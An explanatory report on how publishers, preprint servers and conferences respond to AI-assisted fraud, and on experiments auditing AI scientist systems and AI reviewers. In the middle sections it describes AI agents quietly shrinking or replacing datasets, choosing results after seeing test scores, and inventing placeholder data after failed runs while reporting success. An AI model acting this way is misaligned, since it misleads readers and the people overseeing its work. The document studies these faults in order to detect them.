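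arXiv does not carry out peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a paper belongs on the site and meets basic standards. In an article for 404 Media, Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Good papers can be delayed for days or weeks as a result. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held back for a closer look had risen even faster.

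Conferences and journals need more work from their volunteer reviewers, because someone has to read each paper properly. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. According to ICLR (2026), 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per reviewer. Journals have to find reviewers one paper at a time. If an editor needs about 20 invitations to get two reviewers, 100 extra manuscripts mean about 2,000 more invitations, many to the same specialists.

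### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review elsewhere first |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author; an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
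| October 2026 | Each author may make two new submissions a month and have three active at once |

The first rule covers papers with no new results, which arXiv called especially "fast and easy to write" with AI, according to 404 Media. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a language model's output, such as invented references or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich argued that nothing else in such a paper can be trusted. That is a reasonable basis for refusing to spend a moderator's time on it, although careless references don't prove that the results are false.

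After the year-long ban, some authors must get their papers through peer review before arXiv will accept them. Sigurðsson says this depends on the reason for the ban, and that arXiv typically lifts the condition after three such papers.

Abalkina welcomed arXiv's ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but said that research has many rules and few ways to enforce them. Richardson doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban. Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply that thousands of papers with invented references reach arXiv each year, and staff would have to judge every case and hear appeals. If arXiv punished only a few authors, the risk of punishment might be too small to change anyone's behaviour.

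Boboris describes the October limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to need a limit, and moderators dealt with those people individually. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now restricts the flow of science to what its volunteers can handle. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can get from a question to a result in days, and may have good reason to post more than two papers a month. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's allowance for that month.

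Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv set another record in October, the first month of the limit, with 42,152 submissions, 4% more than in September. The increase doesn't show that the limit failed, because most authors never submit three papers in a month and the total might have been higher without it. A better test would be whether moderators now spend less time on the most prolific authors and whether good papers appear sooner.

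### Conferences reject papers over references and AI text

Computer science conferences have concentrated on invented references, partly because these are relatively easy to find. For ICLR 2026, software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web. It flagged many real works, including some whose titles the authors had translated into English. Senior reviewers checked the flags, then the conference's organisers checked them again. At least three people looked at every flagged paper, and the organisers rejected all those confirmed to contain invented references.

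ICLR rejected 779 submissions (4%) for breaking its rules, a higher share than in earlier years. It attributes part of the increase to its check for invented references, but doesn't say how many of the rejected submissions had them.

Other conferences found the problem after peer review. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, cites an analysis that found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted at the 2025 conference of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning venue. Jessica asks whether such papers should be retracted or corrected, and what one false reference implies about the rest of a paper. The organisers of ACL, a language technology conference, took a severe approach in 2026, rejecting more than 100 papers they had already accepted (ACL, 2026). The authors may resubmit them through the normal process.

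This kind of rule will probably catch fewer papers each year, as invented references become rarer.

NeurIPS required people to write the text of its 2026 position papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. These papers argue for a view and need not report new experiments. The organisers used the Pangram detector, which divides a paper into passages and reports the share that it classifies as AI-generated. With Pangram's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of papers scored at least 90%. A long passage might be flagged because of a few sentences, so the organisers also tried passages of about 100 words, and the proportion of papers scoring at least 90% fell to 12.7%.

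According to NeurIPS (2026), the organisers rejected 178 papers (18.4%), and for another 123 they asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rule. Pangram had performed well in their tests, where none of 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 50% or more. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.9%.

It was harder to tell whether Pangram would flag human writing that AI had only polished. The organisers tested it on ten such passages and found no false alarms, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26% per passage. A wrong result for a whole paper is less likely, because in most cases the organisers rejected a paper only if it scored at least 80%. Still, ten passages is a very small test for a decision that affected about 300 papers.

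Authors who appealed had to provide a version history showing the paper before the AI edits, immediately after them and in its final form, and had to show that the AI had added no new substance. The organisers said they might accept equivalent evidence, but an author who had kept no earlier drafts would have had little to send. The organisers deliberately put the burden of proof on authors, and they expect this kind of audit trail to become standard.

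### Signed images

A version history can show who developed an argument, but a paper about an experiment needs evidence that the experiment took place. Van Rossum wants publishers to ask for such evidence routinely. Van Rossum's *Trust and Integrity* (2026) says detection is likely to remain very difficult and "often insufficient" because AI makes it so easy to fabricate text and images. *The research integrity hub connecting the dots in a dynamic landscape* (2024), an update on the Hub in The Scholarly Kitchen, had already warned that fabricated data were largely undetectable.

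STM is preparing a pilot with signed images. A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and if someone changes even one pixel of the image, the signature no longer matches. The pilot would have four steps:

1. A researcher uploads the original image to a secure repository, and the head of the research group certifies it.
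2. The repository signs the image and stores it.
3. The researcher submits the manuscript with a link to the signed image.
4. The editor requests the signed image and compares it with the figure in the manuscript.

This would prove that the image existed in that form when the researcher uploaded it and that a named person vouched for it, but not that a microscope produced it, because someone could upload a generated image. Proving that would require the instrument itself to sign the file. *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, from the US Office of Research Integrity, notes that researchers could then show that an image came from a specific instrument at a specific time, and defend themselves against false accusations.

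Proof of authenticity faces bigger obstacles than the technology. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research integrity content provenance and C2PA* (2025) proposes using C2PA, an existing standard for recording a media file's origin and edits. STM's *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research*, a report on blots and microscope images, found that technical solutions were available but reported significant problems with standards, governance and acceptance by researchers. For example, someone has to maintain a trust store, STM's term for the list of instruments and organisations whose signatures count.

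Signing gives honest authors an extra step for every image. If journals accepted only signatures made by the instrument, laboratories with old instruments would face a larger burden. Many of these laboratories are in poorer countries, and an editor who treated a missing signature as suspicious would be penalising them for their equipment.

Even a signature from the instrument doesn't verify what the image shows. A real photograph of a blot can have the wrong label or show a different sample from the one the paper describes. Signing would be most effective against generated images and against reused ones, which would have an old date.

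### Raw data and verified identity

Depositing raw data gives editors and readers something to check beyond the finished paper, and Carlisle's work at *Anaesthesia* showed how much this can reveal. Deposited data also makes later investigations easier. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why we must work together to harden the scholarly supply chain* (2025) points out that investigators now depend on records kept by the researchers, and that nobody has agreed what counts as sufficient evidence. A dishonest author can say that the files are lost, which would not work as an excuse if the journal had required them at submission.

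But an author can deposit a generated dataset, so the deposit is much stronger evidence if a laboratory instrument or hospital system sent the data directly to the repository and the author couldn't change them afterwards. To deposit data, honest authors have to organise and document their files, and those who study patients must also protect the patients' privacy.

Someone also has to examine the data. At Carlisle's rate of three hours per paper, checking everything that goes through the Hub would take 600,000 hours a month, or about 4,000 full-time staff. Checking a random 1% would take about 40 staff. Random checks would miss most cases of fraud, but they would give publishers their first good estimate of how much fraud the screening misses.

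Identity checks are cheaper and already common. More than 7,000 journals collect ORCID identifiers, which are permanent numbers that distinguish researchers with the same name. Some publishers also require an institutional email address or a link to a university profile. These checks make it harder to invent a co-author or pose as a reviewer, as happened at Hindawi. They can also prevent people from adding a colleague's name without permission, if every listed author has to confirm the submission. Sigurðsson says outsiders have even submitted papers to arXiv in the name of large physics collaborations without their knowledge.

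Researchers who are between jobs, work independently or have no institutional email account may fail such checks even if their work is good. arXiv's endorsement rule creates a similar problem for newcomers who don't know an established author. A verified name also doesn't show who did the work. Most people who buy authorship use their real names, so they could pass an identity check.

### Keeping pace, proving authenticity or changing the rewards

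Chris Graf, the research integrity director at Springer Nature, is hopeful that publishers can stay ahead of AI-assisted fraud. His team has tripled in recent years to 55 people. In Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026), he argues that publishers have begun to share tools and information more than he expected, so they can respond when paper mills change their methods. This is plausible for large mills. A mill that submits thousands of manuscripts has to reuse email accounts, reviewers or customers, and publishers working together can find these connections even if each paper is well written.

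The argument is weaker for a person who makes one fraudulent paper with a chatbot, because there may be nothing to connect it to. Coverage is also limited. The Hub screens about 2.4 million manuscripts a year, but 5.7 million papers were published in 2024, and journals receive more manuscripts than they publish. Some large publishers have their own systems, but a paper mill can still look for journals with weaker checks.

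Graf and van Rossum disagree less than their forecasts suggest. Graf also wants markers of trust attached to research, and says that publishers are working with manufacturers of the machines that produce western blots. Van Rossum doesn't propose closing the Hub. They differ in how much they expect from detection. The evidence so far favours van Rossum on single images and datasets, where AI has already defeated most existing checks, but his alternative is still untested. A successful pilot with a few willing laboratories would show that signing is practical, but not that thousands of journals will insist on it or that people won't find ways round it.

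Vincent Larivière, who studies scholarly communication at the University of Montreal, thinks the problem lies in what science rewards. He says in *AI research papers are getting better, and it's a big problem* (Dzieza, 2026) that measuring productivity by number of publications pushes researchers towards small problems that are sure to produce a paper. AI could help with important problems, but people are using it to "pad CVs". Neither detection nor proof of authenticity deals with this, because a formulaic paper can have real data, a real author and a valid signature on every figure, and still be written only to raise a publication count.

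Richardson's criticism of arXiv's ban is also about incentives. A rare punishment does little to offset a reliable reward. He adds that in computer science and AI, a paper on arXiv can bring status by itself, so the site now attracts people who want something to show an employer, even though it has no peer review.

STM agrees that lasting solutions require changes to how institutions evaluate researchers, but publishers don't decide whom universities hire. Governments can act more directly. After the Hindawi retractions, China required university researchers to declare their retracted papers. That makes getting caught worse for researchers, but someone still has to catch the fraud. Removing the reward for extra papers would work even against fraud that nobody detects.

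Employers count papers because it is quick and seems objective. A promotion committee could instead read three papers chosen by each candidate, so a fortieth paper would add very little to a candidate's case. The committee would need more time and some knowledge of the field. It would also face the same difficulty as a journal's reviewers, because a candidate could buy three excellent papers.

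## Experiments on AI systems that write and review papers

Signed images and deposited data help to show that people carried out an experiment. When software does a whole study on a computer, it can save every program it runs and every result it gets, so keeping a complete record takes little effort. Journals still mostly judge the finished paper. In a study at Carnegie Mellon University, an AI auditor that saw only the papers did little better than chance at telling whether the research behind them was faulty. With the logs and code, it was right about four times in five.

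### How an AI scientist system makes a paper

AI scientist systems plan a study, run it and write it up with little human help. One of the earliest to cover the whole process was The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe its four phases:

1. A person names an area of machine learning. The system proposes ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for an experiment. It then searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
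2. The system writes code and runs the experiment. The newer version explores many variations, like the branches of a tree. It gets a simple version working, adjusts the settings, runs the main experiments and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best result at each stage becomes the starting point for the next.
3. The system takes notes after each experiment and uses them to fill in a blank conference paper, section by section. It searches for work to cite over 20 rounds.
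4. A program called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Sakana's researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper.

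The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Sakana's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Three average workshop submissions would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time, so the trial was too small to show whether the AI papers were worse than usual. People also had more influence than the phrase "fully AI-generated" suggests. They didn't edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and one of their criteria was that the code correctly implemented the idea, which was what the workshop's reviewers were least able to check.

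### Stronger systems in 2026

Later systems produce far more papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Analemma that wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, including 13 on AI safety and alignment. Each paper cost about $1,120. Spick made a paper with Prism in only 26 minutes, but FARS chooses its own questions and runs new experiments to answer them. Analemma published all 166 papers with their code and logs, so outsiders can see the failures as well as the successes.

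Google has concentrated on making claims traceable. Its ScientistOne system attaches a tag to every factual claim in a draft, pointing to a line in a log, a recorded score or a paper it has retrieved. Ordinary code checks that the numbers match, a language model looks for exaggeration, and the system rewrites or deletes whatever the evidence doesn't support. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, compared it with four other systems by auditing 15 papers from each:

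| Check | Worst result among the other systems | ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 21% of references | 0 of 337 |
| Reported score reproduced when the code was run again | 42% of papers | 12 of 12 |
| Method section matched the code | 20% of papers | 14 of 15 |

Google's researchers designed both ScientistOne and the audit, which gave ScientistOne an advantage. But rerunning code is a fairly objective test, so the other systems' failures are hard to dismiss.

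Its successor worked on 107 research problems from recent conference papers. Nam, Yoon and colleagues report in *ScientistTwo* that it beat the best published human result on 86 of them, by an average of 25.2%, and that none of its 1,814 references was invented. Two AI reviewers rated its papers above the average accepted paper at leading conferences. Those ratings are weaker evidence than the experimental results because the system improves its work through simulated peer review, which is similar to the way its papers were rated.

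Some developers are not aiming for full autonomy. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Ha (2026) describes a system that can work alone or with people, and says that fully autonomous agents explore too narrow a range of ideas. Researchers used a development version of the system to help produce a paper that the artificial life conference ALIFE accepted in 2026.

Rerunning a system's code confirms the number in the paper, but doesn't show that the system arrived at it properly. If the system tried many methods on the same test data and reported only the best, the rerun would reproduce the inflated score.

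### Four opportunities to do bad research

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) looked for this and three other faults in two systems that anyone can download, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. Their 2025 preprint of the same title gives the results of individual runs.

The researchers invented a task that the systems could not have memorised. The AI had to develop a program that sorts sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they knew what honest results should look like.

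One experiment tested whether the systems would choose easy data. The researchers asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets, which covered five levels of difficulty and were listed in random order under random names. In some runs, the list included the best previous score for each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist took 47% of its choices from the easiest level when the scores were shown and 18% when they were not. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, which is arbitrary but doesn't favour its own method.

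Another experiment checked whether the AI systems cheated by using the test data. Machine learning researchers normally train a program on one set of examples, compare versions on a second (the validation set) and use a third (the test set) only once, at the end. The Carnegie Mellon team secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a program that hadn't seen those labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%, and a higher score would suggest that it had.

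Both systems sometimes replaced the data, though neither looked at the answers. Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in one of 20 runs and made up its own in another, and neither paper mentioned it. The AI Scientist shrank or replaced the dataset in five of its 20 runs. It reported a perfect score in three of these, and its papers did not always disclose the change. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping. Someone reading a paper that did not mention the change would believe that the system had solved the original problem, when it had worked on a smaller or different one.

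The researchers also supplied two equally good ways of measuring accuracy and arranged the test labels so that results would look better on one than on the other. Neither system consistently picked the measure with the better results. When the instructions began with the measure that gives more weight to varied shapes, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not its results looked better. The AI Scientist used something other than the two measures in 16 of 40 runs. This was careless rather than dishonest, but it meant the papers did not answer the question as set.

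### Choosing results after the fact

The clearest fault was in how the systems decide which result to report. Both use a language model to compare candidate experiments, and their developers let that model see the test scores. The researchers gave the model five candidates, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so the worst candidate had the best score, and changed nothing else. A sound selection process would still have chosen the same candidate.

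| Candidate chosen (200 trials per condition) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reporting only the best of many results can mislead readers even if nobody fabricates anything. Suppose a system tests 20 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 examples. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the methods' errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average, so the paper will report nearly 73%. Rerunning the code will reproduce that score, even though the method is no better than the others.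 Formulaic health papers can contain false findings for the same reason.

Developers could largely prevent this by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice. A better language model would not be enough, because the system would still show it the scores. For data replacement, the model's ability may matter more. The AI Scientist wrote its code with o3-mini, a model well behind those of late 2026, and a stronger one might have less trouble with the original data.

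### What the logs and code added

To test whether a checker could detect these faults, the researchers collected equal numbers of faulty and clean projects. They added a fifth fault, dataset fabrication, which covers making up, replacing or shrinking a dataset without saying so. A language model with written rules on what to look for audited the projects, both from the paper alone and from the paper together with the logs and code.

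Its accuracy was 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with everything. The researchers also report F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.81. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

Because half of the projects were faulty, accuracy and F1 together give an approximate sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The last row of the table applies these rates to a more realistic case, in which one project in ten has the fault.

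| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.7% | 81.5% |
| Faulty projects flagged (sensitivity) | about 34% | about 79% |
| Clean projects flagged | about 26% | about 16% |
| Flags that are right if 10% of projects are faulty | about 12% | about 36% |

If 10% of projects were faulty, a flag based on the paper alone would barely raise the probability of a fault above 10%. Also using the logs and code would make a flag worth investigating, although most flags would still be wrong. Similarly, patient records allowed Carlisle to find false data that was not apparent from the summaries.

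But the comparison partly depends on how the researchers made the faulty projects. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To plant a data leak, for example, they changed the code so that test examples got into the training data, and changed the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no clue to the fault, so an auditor who saw only the paper could not detect it.

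The preprint makes it possible to check how much this matters. It used four faults and got lower overall accuracy (51.4% and 74.0%), but it lists the results separately:

| Fault | Origin | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of dataset | The system's own | 57.5% | 72.5% | 15.0 |
| Results chosen after the fact | The system's own | 53.5% | 70.0% | 16.5 |
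| Unsuitable measure of accuracy | Planted | 49.0% | 73.5% | 24.5 |
| Test data used in training | Planted | 45.5% | 80.0% | 34.5 |

The logs and code also helped with the systems' own faults, but only about half as much as with the planted ones. The main finding therefore holds, though a journal would probably gain less than the overall figures suggest.

The auditor also had advantages that a journal would lack. The fault to look for was known in advance, and the researchers warn that their rules may not work for faults they did not anticipate. The logs were genuine apart from the researchers' own changes, whereas a dishonest author could edit logs or have a language model write false ones.

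Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah want journals and conferences to require logs and code for research that AI systems carry out. They acknowledge that storing the files will be a burden and that some systems are proprietary, but argue that AI can do much of the reading.

### Faults in papers that nobody tampered with

Analemma recruited 55 volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers. The reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output. They flagged integrity problems in 39 papers (27.9%). Among the reviews that recorded a formal violation, 16 described fabricated results and 20 described methods or comparisons that did not exist as the paper presented them.

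Nobody planted these faults, so the figure is more realistic than one from a laboratory test, but it may still be too low. At least 31 of the 39 papers were flagged by only one reviewer. Some of these had no other reviewer, but people evidently can miss problems even with the full record. Two of the named reviewers had helped develop FARS. Because nobody reviewed the papers without the logs, the exercise doesn't show how much the logs helped.

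The papers were also mostly weak in ordinary ways. On a scale where 6 means acceptance, they averaged 3.23, and only two of the 95 papers with more than one review averaged 6. Reviewers complained most often about experiments that were too narrow to support the conclusion.

Invented data often seems to follow a technical failure. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites studies of logs in which an experiment failed to run and the AI made up placeholder data, then reported results as if the experiment had worked. The benchmark tests how systems behave under pressure to finish a task they can't complete honestly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, report that 34.2% of the benchmark's 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. The developers designed the tasks to tempt the systems, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in normal use.

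### Can software recognise poor reasoning across a whole paper?

Logs are not always available, so some researchers have looked for better evidence in the paper itself. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-written papers often have plausible parts that don't connect. For example, a paper may include a table that no other section uses. Their benchmark, SciSlopBench, pairs 390 AI-written papers with human-written papers on similar problems. The AI papers came from FARS and from Agents4Science, a 2025 event for research by AI systems.

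They used six measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a measure correctly picks out the AI paper, and guessing would give 0.5.

| What the measure counts | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sections, figures and tables that no other section mentions | 0.905 |
| Material in method diagrams that doesn't help to explain the method | 0.809 |
| Citations that the text doesn't relate to other work | 0.793 |
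| Papers with a results table but no concrete example | 0.764 |
| Sentences that largely repeat an earlier section | 0.723 |
| Main claims with nothing leading up to them | 0.586 |
| All six combined | 0.859 |

Binoculars, a detector based on how predictable the words are, scored 0.687, and the better of two AI reviewers scored 0.685. A single measure scored 0.905, which was better than the combination.

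An editor has a harder task, because a submission doesn't come with a matching human-written paper to compare it with. At a threshold that flags 5% of the human papers, the best measure flags 65% of the AI papers and the combination only 27%. If one in ten submissions were AI-written, 59% of the best measure's flags at this threshold would be correct.

Even that may be optimistic. Every human paper in the benchmark had been accepted at a leading venue, while the FARS papers were short by design and had not been selected for quality. The cancer classifier had the same weakness, since its controls came partly from elite journals. The measures also respond to weak papers written by humans. When Oh and colleagues applied them to ICLR submissions, papers with low review scores looked more AI-like. The combined score separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year from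 2017 to 2025, and most of those years came before ChatGPT. The measures are therefore better at finding incoherent papers than at proving who wrote them.

### Does revision remove the fault or only the signal?

Oh and colleagues then had a language model revise the AI papers. When given general instructions to improve the text, it left many of the problems in place. When also given the definitions and locations of the problems, it lowered the scores without fixing the reasoning. In one paper, it removed a repeated sentence along with four citations that readers needed. In another, it added references to three sections, three tables and two figures throughout the conclusion, so that everything was mentioned, but the argument was no clearer.

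A third method, which worked better, used a second model to check every change against the original paper, the code and the experimental results, and to reverse any change they did not support. In the paper with the scattered references, this method added only one reference, to the table that supported the claim. Overall, the gap between the AI and human papers was 63% smaller with this method than with the best general revision.

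Without the second model, the scores came even closer to the human average, but 23% of revision rounds broke a safeguard, such as the rule that reported numbers must stay the same. No rounds broke a safeguard when the second model was used. Judging the revisions by scores alone would therefore have favored the worse version.

Careful revision can therefore fix the fault but also remove the signal, which helps readers but makes the signal less useful to editors. Revision fixes only how the paper presents its reasoning. A system that chose its result after seeing the test scores could write a paper in which every table has a purpose and every claim has a reference, and the claimed improvement would still be false.

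### AI systems as peer reviewers

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a report that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. Reviewers disclosed some AI use in 74.5% of the FARS reviews, mostly to polish the language or summarise the paper. Neither figure measures the share of reviews that AI wrote.

How well an AI reviewer does depends on which mistakes matter. Sakana's Automated Reviewer predicted the decisions on 2025 conference papers about as well as one human committee predicted another's in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS. Both had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the average of their success rates on accepted and rejected papers. But their errors were almost exactly opposite:

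| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 52% | 17% |
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 17% | 52% |

A conference that relied on this reviewer would accept about three times as many of the papers that it now rejects. An AI reviewer from Stanford was also lenient, giving the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from people who could see the logs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation".

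An AI reviewer can be lenient without favouring text written by AI. The Stanford reviewer gave 110 papers from six other AI systems an average score of only 2.74, so it does not rate all AI-written papers highly. To demonstrate favouritism, researchers would have to compare AI and human papers of equal quality. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Sharma, Joachims and Dean that adjusts for quality. They distinguish an inherent preference for AI authors from a simpler explanation, which is that a reviewer who relies on superficial signs of quality will reward any paper that has them, and language models are good at producing them.

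Rewording a paper can change an AI reviewer's score even if the content stays the same. AI reviewers have also accepted papers that researchers deliberately made unsound.

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such reviewing could become entrenched. Let *x* be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and *y* the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs. The advantage of each habit over careful work is:

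Advantage for authors = *α* + *βy*

Advantage for reviewers = *γ* + *κx*

If *α* is −0.2, *γ* is −0.3, and *β* and *κ* are both 0.5, authors gain from writing for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial. Reviewers gain from superficial reviewing once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance, because those authors produce more papers to review. Careful work becomes the norm if both shares start below these thresholds. If both start above them, writing for acceptance and superficial reviewing become the norm, and no single author or reviewer gains by changing.

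A conference could carefully audit a random share *a* of papers, which would change the authors' advantage to *α* + *β*(1 − *a*)*y*. With these numbers, it would have to audit more than 60% of papers to be sure of restoring careful work. Auditing fewer might be enough if the audits started before the habits spread. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at a real conference.

### How many errors AI can find

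Finding a specific error is a narrower task than judging a paper, and AI has improved at it. In 2025 researchers introduced SPOT, a benchmark of real papers containing errors that their human authors had made. According to Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, the results showed that language models struggled to identify errors reliably. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tool, found more than half of the 29 errors in a subset of 26 papers.

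That subset contained only faulty equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science, which a reader can check without seeing any data. It included so few errors that the model's true sensitivity could easily be 35% or 70%. Some of the errors may also have been in the model's training data, since they were already public.

Real errors with a confirmed explanation are scarce, so most newer benchmarks use planted ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten papers. It cites similar work at the University of Chicago in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve systems. One of them looks up cited papers, checks the algebra with software and runs code to verify numbers. That system was far better than the others at finding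 false citations in astrophysics, but not in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already.

A tool that finds most errors is still of limited use if people must sort through many false alarms to find them. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) gives an extreme example. In one test, the program found 67 of 68 planted fake citations and broken cross-references, with no false alarms. When it ran all its checks on real papers, it produced an average of 65 findings per paper. A language model judged 379 of the most prominent findings and rated 14% as correct, 60% as wrong and 26% as uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from real references that the program could not find in databases.

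### What planted errors can't show

Planted errors are useful for comparing checkers. If two checkers read the same altered papers, the one that finds more of the planted errors is better at finding errors of that kind. Researchers can also compare how well one checker does with and without logs, provided that the planted error could have left some sign in the paper as well as in the logs.

Planted errors are less useful for measuring positive predictive value. A paper with one planted error may also contain its authors' own errors, so an unexpected flag could be a false alarm or a discovery. Testing the checker on unaltered copies doesn't solve this, because they may contain the same original errors. It can be hard to tell whether a flag is correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), for example, examined 20 cases in which an AI auditor had flagged scientific code that passed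 the benchmark's tests. Some flags pointed to real differences between the code and its description, and others to contradictions in the benchmark's own instructions.

A checker's sensitivity also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a checker finds 90% of false citations and 30% of results chosen after the fact. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it finds 60% of the errors. If nine in ten errors in real papers are of the second kind, it will find only 36%. Nobody knows the true mix, so a single benchmark figure can't predict what share of errors a checker will find at a journal.

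Language models often write the planted errors, and may produce the kind that other language models notice. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) acknowledges this problem. People who checked a sample of its planted errors found 82.5% valid. If the rest were not errors, a perfect reviewer would appear to miss about 17.5% of the planted errors.

The FARS papers would allow a more realistic test, because their code and logs are public and their faults arose naturally. One group of experts could review only the papers, and another could also use the code and logs. A third group could then investigate every fault the first two suspected, without knowing which group had reported it. This would measure how much the code and logs help reviewers find faults, and how many of their suspicions are right. It would still miss any fault that neither group suspected.

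## Checking AI-written research on AI safety

AI companies have begun to automate research on AI safety, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Different results need different kinds of checking. A program can verify a mathematical proof line by line. Researchers can score a new training method on test questions that its inventor never saw. But no single test can show whether a new model is safe to release, so people have to weigh a lot of indirect evidence. The more a result depends on such judgement, the more checking it resembles ordinary peer review and shares the weaknesses that paper mills exploit.

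### What people still check in a machine-checked proof

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. One version is in Lean, a formal language that lets a program verify every step. The other is in ordinary mathematical prose and is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

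Five physicists examined the material before its public release. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they say that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". To answer it, they compared the definitions and the problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checked that the Lean version matched the prose.

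This work was necessary because the theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction relies on.

Lean can't show who deserves credit for a proof, because it has no information about who had an idea first. A question about credit arose over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Scientific American reports that the AI used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

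Some mathematicians objected to the committee withholding the proof during its review. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful because readers receive the material with an account of what it establishes. But they concede that a group should not set such a policy for itself. On 25 November they released everything they still held, marked as unassessed.

A larger release the month before shows how often formal code can differ from the announced result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, examines 722 papers that OpenAI published together. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of those (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same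 paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

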